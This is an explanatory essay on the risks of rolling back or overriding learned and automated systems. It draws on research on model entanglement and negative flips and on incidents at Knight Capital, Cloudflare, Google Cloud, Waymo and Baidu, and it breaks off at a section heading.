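Suppose a damp alarm in the heated house takes its temperature from the heating controller. During the 15 days when the sensor read 2 °C too low, the alarm learned to add 2 °C. Once the occupants replace the sensor, the alarm still adds 2 °C, so it treats a room at 18 °C as if it were at 20 °C and may miss the damp. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes the general pattern, in which a model fits the errors of a miscalibrated input, so a silent correction of that input can suddenly disrupt the model.

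### Entanglement and undeclared consumers

Sculley and colleagues at Google call the underlying problem entanglement. A learned model mixes its inputs, so changing one can alter how much the model relies on all the others when it next learns. If the occupants of the heated house coarsen the motion sensor's data, for example, the controller may come to rely more on the time of day. Sculley and colleagues sum this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and also apply it to thresholds, learning settings and the choice of training data.

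When models are entangled, improving one can make the whole system worse. Suppose three models vote on ten cases. Each is wrong on two cases that the other two get right, so the majority is right every time. An engineer then replaces the first model with a version that is wrong on only one case, but the second model is wrong on that case too. The first model's score rises from 8 to 9, while the majority vote's score falls from 10 to 9. Rolling back one of the three models could have the same effect.

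Another form of entanglement is the correction cascade, in which one model learns to correct another. Suppose a hospital's model predicts how many days each patient will stay, and predicts one day too many for children. The children's ward trains a small model to subtract a day from these predictions, and the pharmacy trains a third model on the ward's figures. If the hospital corrects the first model, the ward's model still subtracts a day. It predicts three days for a child who will stay four, and the pharmacy prepares the child's take-home medicines a day early. Sculley and colleagues warn that such a chain can reach a deadlock in which improving any single part harms the whole system. They suggest giving the first model the information it needs to distinguish the cases, such as the patient's age, or building a separate model for the ward.

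The hospital may not know that the ward's model exists. An undeclared consumer is a program that uses a model's output without the model owner's knowledge, often by reading a log or a shared file. A related danger is that a model can depend on an input that nobody remembers it uses. In one of the paper's examples, a company introduces new product numbers but keeps the old ones in its data to ease the change. A model still relies on the old numbers for some products when, a year later, someone deletes the code that supplies them.

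An operator can prepare by keeping a register of consumers that lists, for each output, who reads it, which version they have tested, what their program does if the output stops, and whom to call. People forget to fill in registers, so it helps to have access controls that require a program to identify itself before it can read anything. Sculley and colleagues also describe a tool that checks automatically whether data sources and features carry the right annotations, which makes it safer to move or delete them.

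The register takes time and is inconvenient. Engineers working to a deadline use whichever signal is easiest to reach, and having to request permission makes a signal harder to reach. The register also won't list someone who copies figures from a screen into a spreadsheet. An operator could find such people by switching the output off for ten minutes at an announced time and waiting for complaints, but this would be reckless in a hospital.

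Some systems affect each other through the outside world without exchanging data, so access controls cannot reveal the connection. On a shopping page, for example, one system may choose the products and another the reviews. If the operator rolls back the first, visitors click differently, and the second learns from the changed clicks.

### A better depth model and a worse car detector

Retraining the downstream model could let the damp alarm unlearn its extra 2 °C, but retraining does not always work. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied "self-defeating improvements", in which a better upstream model makes a downstream model worse even after the downstream model has been retrained.

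Their system finds cars and pedestrians with two cameras. One model estimates each point's disparity, which is how far the point shifts between the left and right pictures. A simple program turns the disparities into a three-dimensional map, and separate detectors look for cars and pedestrians in it. The researchers replaced the first model with one trained towards a different goal, which lowered the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors.

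The car detector, Point-RCNN, fell from 39.91 to 38.75 in average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding cars and penalises false alarms. The drop is small, but a second type of detector also fell, from 33.64 to 32.78, and both declined as well when the researchers scored them on a view from above.

The likely cause lies in the relation between disparity and distance:

distance = constant / disparity

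With a constant of 400, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and a point 50 metres away has a disparity of 8. If the model underestimates both disparities by one pixel, the near point appears at 10.3 metres and the far one at 57.1. The original model was trained to reduce errors in distance, which pushed it towards accuracy on far points. The new model was trained to reduce errors in disparity. Its error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that, and most cars are relatively far away.

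#### Three sources of downstream error

Wu and colleagues divide the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts. In simplified notation, four levels of average error are needed:

- L* is the lowest error that any system could reach on the task.
- L† is the lowest error that any detector could reach using this depth model.
- L_H is the lowest error that a detector of the chosen type could reach using it.
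- L is the error of the detector that training actually produced.

The decomposition is then:

L − L* = (L† − L*) + (L_H − L†) + (L − L_H)

The first part is the upstream error, which comes from information that the depth model loses or distorts. The second is the downstream approximation error, which occurs because the chosen type of detector is too simple to make full use of the depth model's output. The third is the downstream estimation error, which comes from limited training data and imperfect training methods.

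Suppose the four levels are 10%, 14%, 15% and 18%. The avoidable error is then 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 points. A new depth model supplies better information, which lowers L† from 14% to 13%, but its output is harder for the detector to learn from, so L_H rises from 15% to 16% and L from 18% to 20%. The avoidable error is now 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 points.

The researchers think the car detector suffered from a larger upstream error, which retraining cannot remove. The pedestrian detector's problem seems to have come instead from including distant people in its training data, because their outlines had become noisier. Point-RCNN's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64 with the new depth model, even though the researchers scored it only on people within 20 metres, where that model was better. When they also trained it only on people within 20 metres, the new depth model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. An engineer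 therefore needs to know which part of the error has grown before choosing a repair.

Wu and colleagues tested improvements, not rollbacks, so applying their result to rollback is an inference. It is a reasonable one because the decomposition doesn't depend on which version is newer. If a detector has adjusted to the new depth model, restoring the old one could increase any of the three parts. Their results also suggest that rollback can help. The depth model with the larger error gave the better car detector, so an operator who prioritizes detecting cars has reason to restore it, provided the matching detector is restored too.

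### Counting the cases that a change breaks

Average accuracy hides this kind of damage, so researchers also count individual cases. In ordinary software, an update is backward compatible if programs built for the old version still work with the new one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, apply the idea to learned models. Their strict definition is:

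for every case: if the old model is right, the new model is right

Few updates meet this standard, so they measure how close an update comes:

compatibility score = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model gets right

They also define a weaker, local form that covers only the cases where a particular user trusts the model. Suppose a doctor has learned to trust a model's predictions for elderly patients. An update that raises its overall accuracy from 95% to 98% can still mislead her if all the remaining errors involve elderly patients.

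Bansal and colleagues paid online workers to sort objects over 150 rounds with help from a program that was right 80% of the time. After 75 rounds, the program's accuracy rose to 85% for some workers. Those whose update introduced new errors did worse than workers whose program stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn when to trust it, while those whose update introduced no new errors did better. The researchers also simulated updates to models that predicted reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. Training on 5,000 cases instead of 200 produced better models every time, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. A model trained on 200 cases is right partly by luck, so updates between two mature models may break fewer cases.

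The negative flip rate measures the same damage as a share of all cases. Suppose an operator tests two models on 1,000 cases. The old model is right on 900, the new one on 920, and both are right on 850.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Upgrading fixes 70 cases and breaks 50, so its negative flip rate is 5% and its compatibility score is 850/900, or 0.94. Rolling back fixes those 50 cases and breaks the 70, so its negative flip rate is 7% and its compatibility score is 850/920, or 0.92. By the time of the rollback, people and programs may have come to rely on the 70 cases that the upgrade fixed.

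A change in accuracy shows only the difference between the number of cases an update fixes and the number it breaks. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates that change accuracy by the same amount, although one breaks one case in ten and the other breaks three. In the table above, accuracy would also have risen by 20 cases if the upgrade had fixed 20 and broken none. Rolling back that upgrade would still have broken 20 cases, because returning to a less accurate model always breaks at least as many cases as the difference in accuracy.

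#### Training a new model to keep the old one's right answers

Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old model got right

A larger λ makes the new model more compatible. In tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, and later gains reduced it more.

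Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied image models that learn extra categories. Each new category leaves less room between the existing ones, so the updated model can misclassify images that the old model classified correctly. Their method pushes the updated model to keep wide margins around the old categories while it learns from the correct answers of both the old model and a separately trained new one.

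On ImageNet, ordinary training gave a negative flip rate of 9.15% and an overall error of 32.88%. One version of the method reduced the flip rate to 6.09% without reducing accuracy, with an error of 32.76%. Another version reduced the flip rate to 6.02%, but its error rose to 34.12%. About two-thirds of the flips remained in both versions. The method also requires extra computing, because the developer has to train the separate new model as well as the final one.

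If an upgrade breaks fewer cases, rolling it back also breaks fewer, provided neither model's accuracy changes. In the example of 1,000 cases, upgrading breaks 50 and rolling back breaks 70. The difference of 20 depends only on the two models' accuracy, so if better training reduced the 50 to 30 without changing either model's accuracy, the 70 would fall to 50.

Developers can use a similar count to limit a veto. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method called ReFrain, which decides when a model should decline to answer but doesn't otherwise change its answers. The developer sets the threshold for declining based on how many originally correct answers would be withheld on a separate set of images.

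Language models have the same problem, and their operators cannot yet predict which cases will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined warning signs that take little compute, such as how far an update shifts a model's output, and found none that universally predicts which cases will get worse. An operator therefore has to run both versions on real cases, including cases from the owners of downstream systems, before updating or rolling back.

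### Knight Capital's repair in 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, engineers at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, tried to stop a fault by removing new software, but the removal spread the fault. Although the system followed written rules rather than rules learned from data, the incident shows how an incomplete rollback can do harm. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events in an order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the order's findings.

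Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. It reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

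When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it. Knight's staff searched for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they uninstalled the new code from the seven working servers, and incoming flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

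In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight ultimately lost over $460 million. Its trades also changed the prices other investors paid and received. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight's engineers had rolled back the code but not the flag on the incoming orders, so the old code misinterpreted the flag. An operator who restores an old model but keeps sending it data in the new format makes the same mistake. Disconnecting the router first would have given Knight's staff time to find the mismatch. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

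Several simple precautions could also have limited the damage. An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails before the market opened with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had designed them as alerts or acted on them. The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to an SEC press release (2013).

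### Cloudflare's feature file in 2025

By contrast, going back to an earlier version repaired a fault on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. One of its products uses a learned model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to make a prediction. A database query produces a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network.

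Cloudflare (2025) reports that an engineer's change to database permissions made the query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of the file. The software that reads the file reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, but the bad file exceeded the limit. The software did not handle that error and crashed, so visitors to many websites saw error pages. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, also found that the failures occurred when Cloudflare's network tried to check requests for bots.

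On an older version of the software, the same file produced no error pages but gave every request a bot score of zero. The zero stood for a missing score, but rules that used it treated it as a real one, so websites that blocked likely bots would have turned away real visitors.

The failure spread to Cloudflare's data store and its login service for companies, which had nothing to do with bots but ran through the same software. Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, also failed to load. The company's control panel used Turnstile on its login page, so most customers could not log in to change their settings during the failure.

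Finding the cause took almost three hours. Only part of the database had received the permissions change, so the file, generated every five minutes, was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff at first suspected an attack. At 13:05 they moved two affected services to the older software, which reduced the harm. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files and finished testing an old one, and by 14:30 they had sent it to the whole network.

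Stopping the production of new files mattered as much as restoring the old one, because a new bad file could otherwise have replaced it within five minutes. The heating controller would likewise relearn its error on the night after a rollback. The restored file was also still compatible with the systems around it, unlike Knight's old code. Recovery still took until 17:06, partly because a backlog of login attempts overloaded the control panel.

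#### A kill switch that caused an outage

Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, an override caused a failure by itself. Cloudflare's engineers were gradually introducing a security change when they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle it. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off. This second change reached every server within seconds, and websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

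Cloudflare (2025) reports that staff had used this kill switch before and followed the standard procedure, but had never used it on a rule that calls up another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the result the rule would have produced and crashed when it found none. The engineers had introduced the addition in stages but made the removal all at once. Turning something off can be riskier than it seems, because a connected program may have no instructions for its absence.

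### Protecting connected systems

#### Reverting a set, and keeping formats readable

When two systems have adjusted to each other, an operator can release and revert them as a set. The operator would revert the depth model together with the detector trained on it, just as one version number should cover all the parts of a single model. Knight's set would have included the code on all eight servers and whatever put the flag on the orders. Reverting a set also discards any sound improvement to the detector along with the faulty depth model, and it may be impossible if another company owns one of the parts.

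A looser arrangement is to keep both versions of an output available, so that each consumer can switch after its own tests. Sculley and colleagues recommend such frozen copies, but warn that they go out of date and that somebody has to maintain them all. Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues studied seven projects for *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018). They describe data as one of the hardest parts to keep under version control, and note that storing every version can be very expensive.

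Formats that both the old and new versions can read make it possible to revert one system alone. The safe order is to install programs that can read both formats, then start sending the new one, and remove the old one only when nobody will need to go back. New meanings also need new names. If Knight had created a new flag, the eighth server would not have started Power Peg. The drawback is that any old field left in place may become a forgotten input, like the old product numbers.

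A search index has the same problem, because its stored numbers have to match the model's. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites 2020 work by Shen and colleagues, who trained new models to produce numbers comparable with the old ones, so that operators do not have to convert the whole collection again. Comparable numbers do not guarantee the same answers, though. When Ricci and colleagues tested that method on ImageNet, the negative flip rate was almost unchanged, at 8.99% compared with 9.15% without it.

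#### Checking limits before loading

Cloudflare's software already had a limit on the number of features, but it crashed when a file exceeded that limit. A better check runs before the program replaces its working file. If the new file is too large, empty or in the wrong format, the check rejects it and the program keeps using the last good one. In May 2026, Cloudflare reported in *Code Orange* that it had adopted this approach.

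The last good file gradually goes out of date, which in bot detection gives new bots more time to get through. A tight limit can reject a legitimate file after the model has grown. The designer also has to decide in advance whether to let everything through or block everything if no good file exists. Cloudflare generally prefers to let traffic through, which makes sense for a shop's website, but a bank might reasonably prefer to block payments for an hour.

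#### Isolated groups and staged rollback

Isolation limits how many people a bad change can reach. Cloudflare now runs separate copies of one of its main services for different groups of customers, and updates the copy for its non-paying customers first. If a change breaks that copy, the company expects to detect the fault and reverse it automatically before it reaches anyone else. Running several copies requires more equipment and monitoring, and non-paying customers bear more of the risk. Isolation also fails if the groups share a source of data, as when a single file reached all of Cloudflare's machines, in hundreds of cities.

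Separate groups make it possible to roll back in stages. If Knight had uninstalled the new code from one server and watched it for a minute, it would have had two faulty servers instead of eight. But staging a rollback leaves the original fault running for longer. Suppose an operator moves 1% of the traffic to the old version, then 10%, then 50% and finally all of it, with ten minutes between steps. The faulty version meanwhile does as much harm as it would do in almost 24 minutes on all the traffic:

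10 × (0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50) = 23.9 minutes

Rolling back everything at once avoids this harm, but if the old version fails, everyone is affected until somebody notices. If noticing takes ten minutes and such a failure would do 100 times as much harm per minute as the present fault, staging is worthwhile when the chance of failure is more than about 2.4%. If the present fault is already as bad as a failed rollback could be, staging only prolongs it. Much of Cloudflare's network was already down, so its decision to test the old file and then send it everywhere at once was sensible.

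#### A way in that does not depend on the failed system

An override is useless if the fault blocks access to it. During both outages, Cloudflare staff could not get into some of the tools they needed, because the company protects those tools with its own security products. A learning thermostat that people can control only through an online app has the same weakness, which a switch on the boiler would fix.

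Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 important services. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 staff practised emergency procedures. The company says its programme of changes would have prevented both outages, but this is its own judgement and cannot be tested directly.

Backup access also creates a security risk, because an attacker could use any extra route into a system. Restricting access to a few people reduces that risk but may mean that none of them is available at night. Staff also need to use the route regularly, on every kind of fault it is meant for, or it may fail as the kill switch did on 5 December.

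## Many overrides at the same time

The failures at Knight Capital and Cloudflare spread along connections between programs. A fleet of similar machines can fail together without such connections, because its members share something limited, such as a road, a power line, a database or a team of remote staff. One driverless taxi that stops and requests help from remote staff causes a short delay. If 800 do so within the same hour, they may block a city's junctions while they wait for the same few people, a problem that a test on one car would not reveal.

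Overrides coincide when they have a common cause, such as a power cut, a lost network, a bad update or a scheduled time.

### Waymo in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but these requests rose so sharply that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

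Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days. Occasional requests from a few cars are easy to handle, but Waymo had not adapted the precaution as its fleet grew.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that some signals failed as early as noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests began to far exceed the usual number at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the Commission's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Three weeks before the filing, the company had refused to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers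 and blackout timeline* (2026) reported.

The 1,593 stops include some caused by ordinary congestion, so they overstate the effect of the dark signals. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted stops as cars. Its count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve fits Waymo's percentage.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports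 that the mayor texted the locations of stalled cars to Waymo's chief executive. The city acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout.

Some experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, which would have made extra staff useless. The surge in requests shows that many cars could still reach Waymo, though others may have lost contact.

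Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. SFCTA reports that the company has introduced a triage system and more training for hotline staff, but that it would not tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that is enough. Seven companies, including Waymo, answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often their staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

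Dozens of Waymo cars became stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Before a storm that November, Waymo reduced its fleet and then paused the service. Flooding still stranded at least two cars, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Having fewer cars on the road limits how many can need help at once, but the flooding was too different from the December blackout to show whether the changes made after the blackout worked.

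### How a queue for help grows

The following numbers are invented. A company's remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 2. A power cut raises the number to 40 a minute for 15 minutes. In that time 600 requests arrive and the staff answer 150:

requests waiting = (40 − 10) × 15 = 450

If the staff answer in order of arrival, the last request from the spike waits 450/10 = 45 minutes, three times as long as the spike lasted. After the spike, new requests still arrive at 2 a minute, so the backlog shrinks by only 8 a minute:

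time to clear the backlog = 450 / (10 − 2) ≈ 56 minutes

A fleet of 800 cars could produce this spike if each car sent a help request once every 20 minutes, instead of the normal rate of about once every 400 minutes.

Before the power cut, the staff would have looked more than sufficient. If cars needed help independently, at an average of 2 requests a minute, more than 10 requests would arrive in the same minute only about once in 12 weeks. That calculation doesn't apply in a blackout, because every car may need help for the same reason at the same time.

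Doubling the staff's capacity to 20 requests a minute would leave 300 requests waiting at the end of the spike and cut the longest wait to 15 minutes. Halving the requests to 20 a minute, with the original staff, would leave 150 waiting, with the same longest wait. Reducing requests is usually cheaper, because the extra staff would have little to do on most days. Waymo's blackout marking is an attempt to reduce requests.

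A real queue could be worse than this example. A waiting car may block other cars, which then send their own requests for help. If cars resend unanswered requests and the system counts each one as new, the queue grows even if no more cars are stuck. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspects that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests can make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures from San Francisco. When that happens, staff may have to free one particular car before any other can move, and that car's request may be far down the queue.

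### Robotaxis in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. Police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours. A passenger on an elevated road said customer service had not answered repeated calls, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

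Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published by 凤凰网, says that losing the connection triggered a rule to stop on the spot, but names no official source for this. If the account is right, each car did what its designers had considered safe, and together the cars blocked main roads. Smith has long argued that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition, its term for a safe state, needs a minimum standard.

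China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous driving a few weeks later, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that authorisations had resumed. The Chinese commentary also describes a proposed national standard, drafted by June, that would require a car to handle the situation by itself when communications are unstable or remote help fails.

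### Thermostats that switch on together

Heaters in different homes normally switch on and off at different times, so their total demand stays well below what it would be if they all ran together. Engineers call this diversity, and a shared override can remove it. Suppose the manufacturer of the invented heating controller finds a fault in its latest model and reverts 100,000 homes to the same fixed schedule, which starts at 6 a.m. If every heater draws 3 kW, demand at that moment is:

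100,000 × 3 kW = 300 MW

If each heater runs for 20 minutes and the starts are spread evenly over two hours, no more than a sixth of the heaters run at once:

300 MW × 20/120 = 50 MW

The homes use 100 MWh in both cases. The second peak is lower because the starting times are spread over a much longer period than each heater runs. If they were spread over only 10 minutes, all the heaters would be on between the tenth and twentieth minutes, and the peak would still be 300 MW. After a very cold night, each heater might need to run for an hour, and the two-hour spread would then produce a peak of 150 MW.

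Ordinary thermostat schedules may already cause such peaks. *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (Lee and Zhang, 2022) studied thermostats that let homes cool at night and reheat them in the morning. It estimates that homes reheating at the same time raise the daily peak in electric heating demand by nearly 50%. The estimate is for homes with electric heating, so a region that heats mainly with gas would not yet have the same problem.

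Electricity companies also synchronise thermostats on purpose. In a demand-response event, a company adjusts the thermostats of households that have agreed to it, usually for a few hours when supply is short. Evaluations of these programmes commonly find that between a tenth and a third of participants override an event. The rates are hard to compare because one programme may count everyone who changes the setting, while another may count only those who cancel the event.

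People override an event when their own home becomes uncomfortable, and homes warm up or cool down at different speeds, so these overrides are spread out over time. The end of the event is more likely to cause a peak, because all the remaining thermostats may return to their normal settings in the same minute.

*Direct load control of residential water heaters* (Ericson, 2009) reports the rebound in a Norwegian experiment that automatically disconnected water heaters at peak times. The average household used about 0.5 kWh less in each hour of disconnection, then up to 0.28 kWh more than normal in the following hour. In 100,000 such homes, demand would fall by about 50 MW and then rise to as much as 28 MW above normal. The figures for room heating or air conditioning could be quite different.

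### Google Cloud's restart in June 2025

Computers that restart together can overload a shared database in the same way. On 12 June 2025, a fault in a program called Service Control disrupted Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other companies. Service Control checks whether requests to Google's services are authorised and within their limits. According to Google's incident report, a policy change with blank fields reached the program's databases around the world within seconds. New code in Service Control could not handle the blank fields, so it crashed in every region.

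Engineers had built a switch, called a red button, to turn that code off. They finished applying it everywhere within about 40 minutes, and smaller regions began to recover. But in larger regions such as us-central1, the many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all tried to read. Google limited how many copies could start at a time and sent some traffic to other databases, but full recovery in us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

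The switch had removed the original fault, and most of the remaining delay in that region came from the restart. Service Control follows written rules, but rolling back a learned system could have the same effect if a thousand servers fetched the old model's parameters from one store at once.

### Spreading and limiting the load

Google's report identified randomised exponential backoff as a missing precaution. A program whose request fails waits a random time before retrying, and the range of possible waits doubles after each failure. It might wait up to 1 second at first, then up to 2, 4 and 8. Suppose 10,000 copies of a program restart and each sends a request to a database that can handle 500 a second. If they all send their requests in the same second, the load is 20 times what the database can handle. If each chooses a random moment in the next minute, the database receives about 167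 requests a second.

A random delay needs no communication between the units, so it still works when the network has failed. But its designer has to choose the range in advance. Britain's rules for electric-car charging points in homes and workplaces require a random delay of up to 10 minutes by default, so that cars do not all start charging at the moment a cheap tariff begins. Charging usually takes hours, so a 10-minute spread hardly lowers the peak, but it makes demand rise gradually, which gives grid operators time to respond.

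An admission limit caps how many units may act at once and makes the others wait. It can adapt to the actual load, as it did when Google's engineers limited restarts, but it needs a working controller. Staged rollback is a form of admission limit, and so was Waymo's decision to return its cars to their depots in waves.

The same idea can shorten a queue for human help. If the staff in the invented example answer 10 requests a minute, the system could accept new requests only while fewer than 20 are waiting. Each accepted request would then wait no more than about two minutes. Every other car would immediately receive the message "no help available" and use a local default, which is an action it can take without a reply.

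For a robotaxi, the default could be to cross a dark junction as a four-way stop or, if that looks unsafe, to turn into a side street and park. This is the only one of these defences that helps a car with no connection. But the confirmation step existed for a reason, and a bad default would make the same mistake across the whole fleet. Human replies can also be wrong. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) cites a case from the US National Transportation Safety Board in which a remote agent told a robotaxi to pass a school bus that had its lights flashing. A company should therefore compare how often the default and the human replies cause danger, including the danger from cars that wait.

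#### Dangerous cases first

Staff should answer requests about dangerous situations first. Suppose one request in 20 in the invented spike comes from a car that is blocking an ambulance or standing in a fast lane. About 2 such requests would arrive each minute, so staff could answer them almost immediately. The last ordinary request would wait less than a minute longer than the original 45 minutes. Dangerous cases are hard to identify, though, because a car may not detect that the vehicle stuck behind it is an ambulance.

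Emergency services therefore need a separate way to report them, with its own staff. Waymo had a hotline for this, but told the city that the surge in remote assistance requests had also delayed answers to hotline calls. California's new rules require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department can also limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it.

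#### Staffing and drills

A company needs to plan its staffing for the worst event it expects to affect many cars at once, because an average day is a poor guide to it. Handling the spike in the invented example would take four times the usual staff. Keeping that many on duty every day would be wasteful, but the company can train other employees and call them in. The alert Waymo added is useful because every minute of the invented spike without extra help adds 30 requests to the queue. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations. She and Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles, also want extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

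Only a drill can show whether such a plan works under load. Koopman has proposed mock disasters at Waymo's test sites with city officials present. San Francisco's transport agency wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, along with discussion exercises and, where a city asks for them, exercises on the road. The agency had some warning before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

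A discussion exercise can reveal that two teams each expect the other to phone the fire service, but testing an overloaded queue requires a live drill. A company could run one without blocking any streets by replaying the requests from 20 December to its real staff and software, with more cars added. The drill should include the hotline and the return to normal service, since Google's database failed during the recovery. The company should also repeat it as the fleet grows, since Waymo went from just over 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout to about 3,000 two months later.

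### Whether a delay weakens the override

Random delays and admission limits conflict with the principle that anyone who depends on a system should be able to take control of it at once. A householder who turns up the heating and has to wait two hours will reasonably conclude that the control does not work. On a hot day in August 2022, the electricity company Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 Colorado households out of their thermostat controls for several hours because of an emergency on the grid. The households had volunteered for the programme in return for a discount, but many had not expected to lose control. People may respond by leaving the programme or replacing the thermostat, and the grid then loses their help in future emergencies.

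The usual reply is to exempt urgent stops from the delay. This works well for heaters, because switching them off reduces the load on the grid, so only switching them on needs a delay. Exempting stops is harder for robotaxis, because each stopped car takes up road space. A passenger who sees smoke should still be able to stop the car immediately, since passengers rarely all need to do so at the same moment. When the company stops the whole fleet, it can bring the cars in by stages, provided they can drive safely in the meantime.

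An exemption can also cover people who don't want to wait. Britain's charging rules let the owner cancel the random delay. Suppose 5% of the 100,000 households cancel it and start their heaters at 6 a.m. They add 15 MW, and the peak rises from 50 MW to about 62 MW. If everyone cancels, the peak returns to 300 MW. The exemption is therefore safe while few people use it at the same time, but a news report advising everyone to cancel the delay could bring back the full peak.

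Heaters that can run at partial power allow a better compromise. If all 100,000 start at once but draw only 0.5 kW each, demand is 50 MW and every household gets some heat immediately. The controller can then raise each heater to full power in turn and display when this will happen, so that people don't press the button again because they think the heater is broken.

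## When people override well, and what the system learns from it

When a householder cancels a delay or a passenger stops a car, they sometimes catch an error that the system missed and sometimes overrule a good decision. People can also lose practice at work that a system usually does for them. An override can change a learned system's later behaviour, because the system may use it as training data.

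### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

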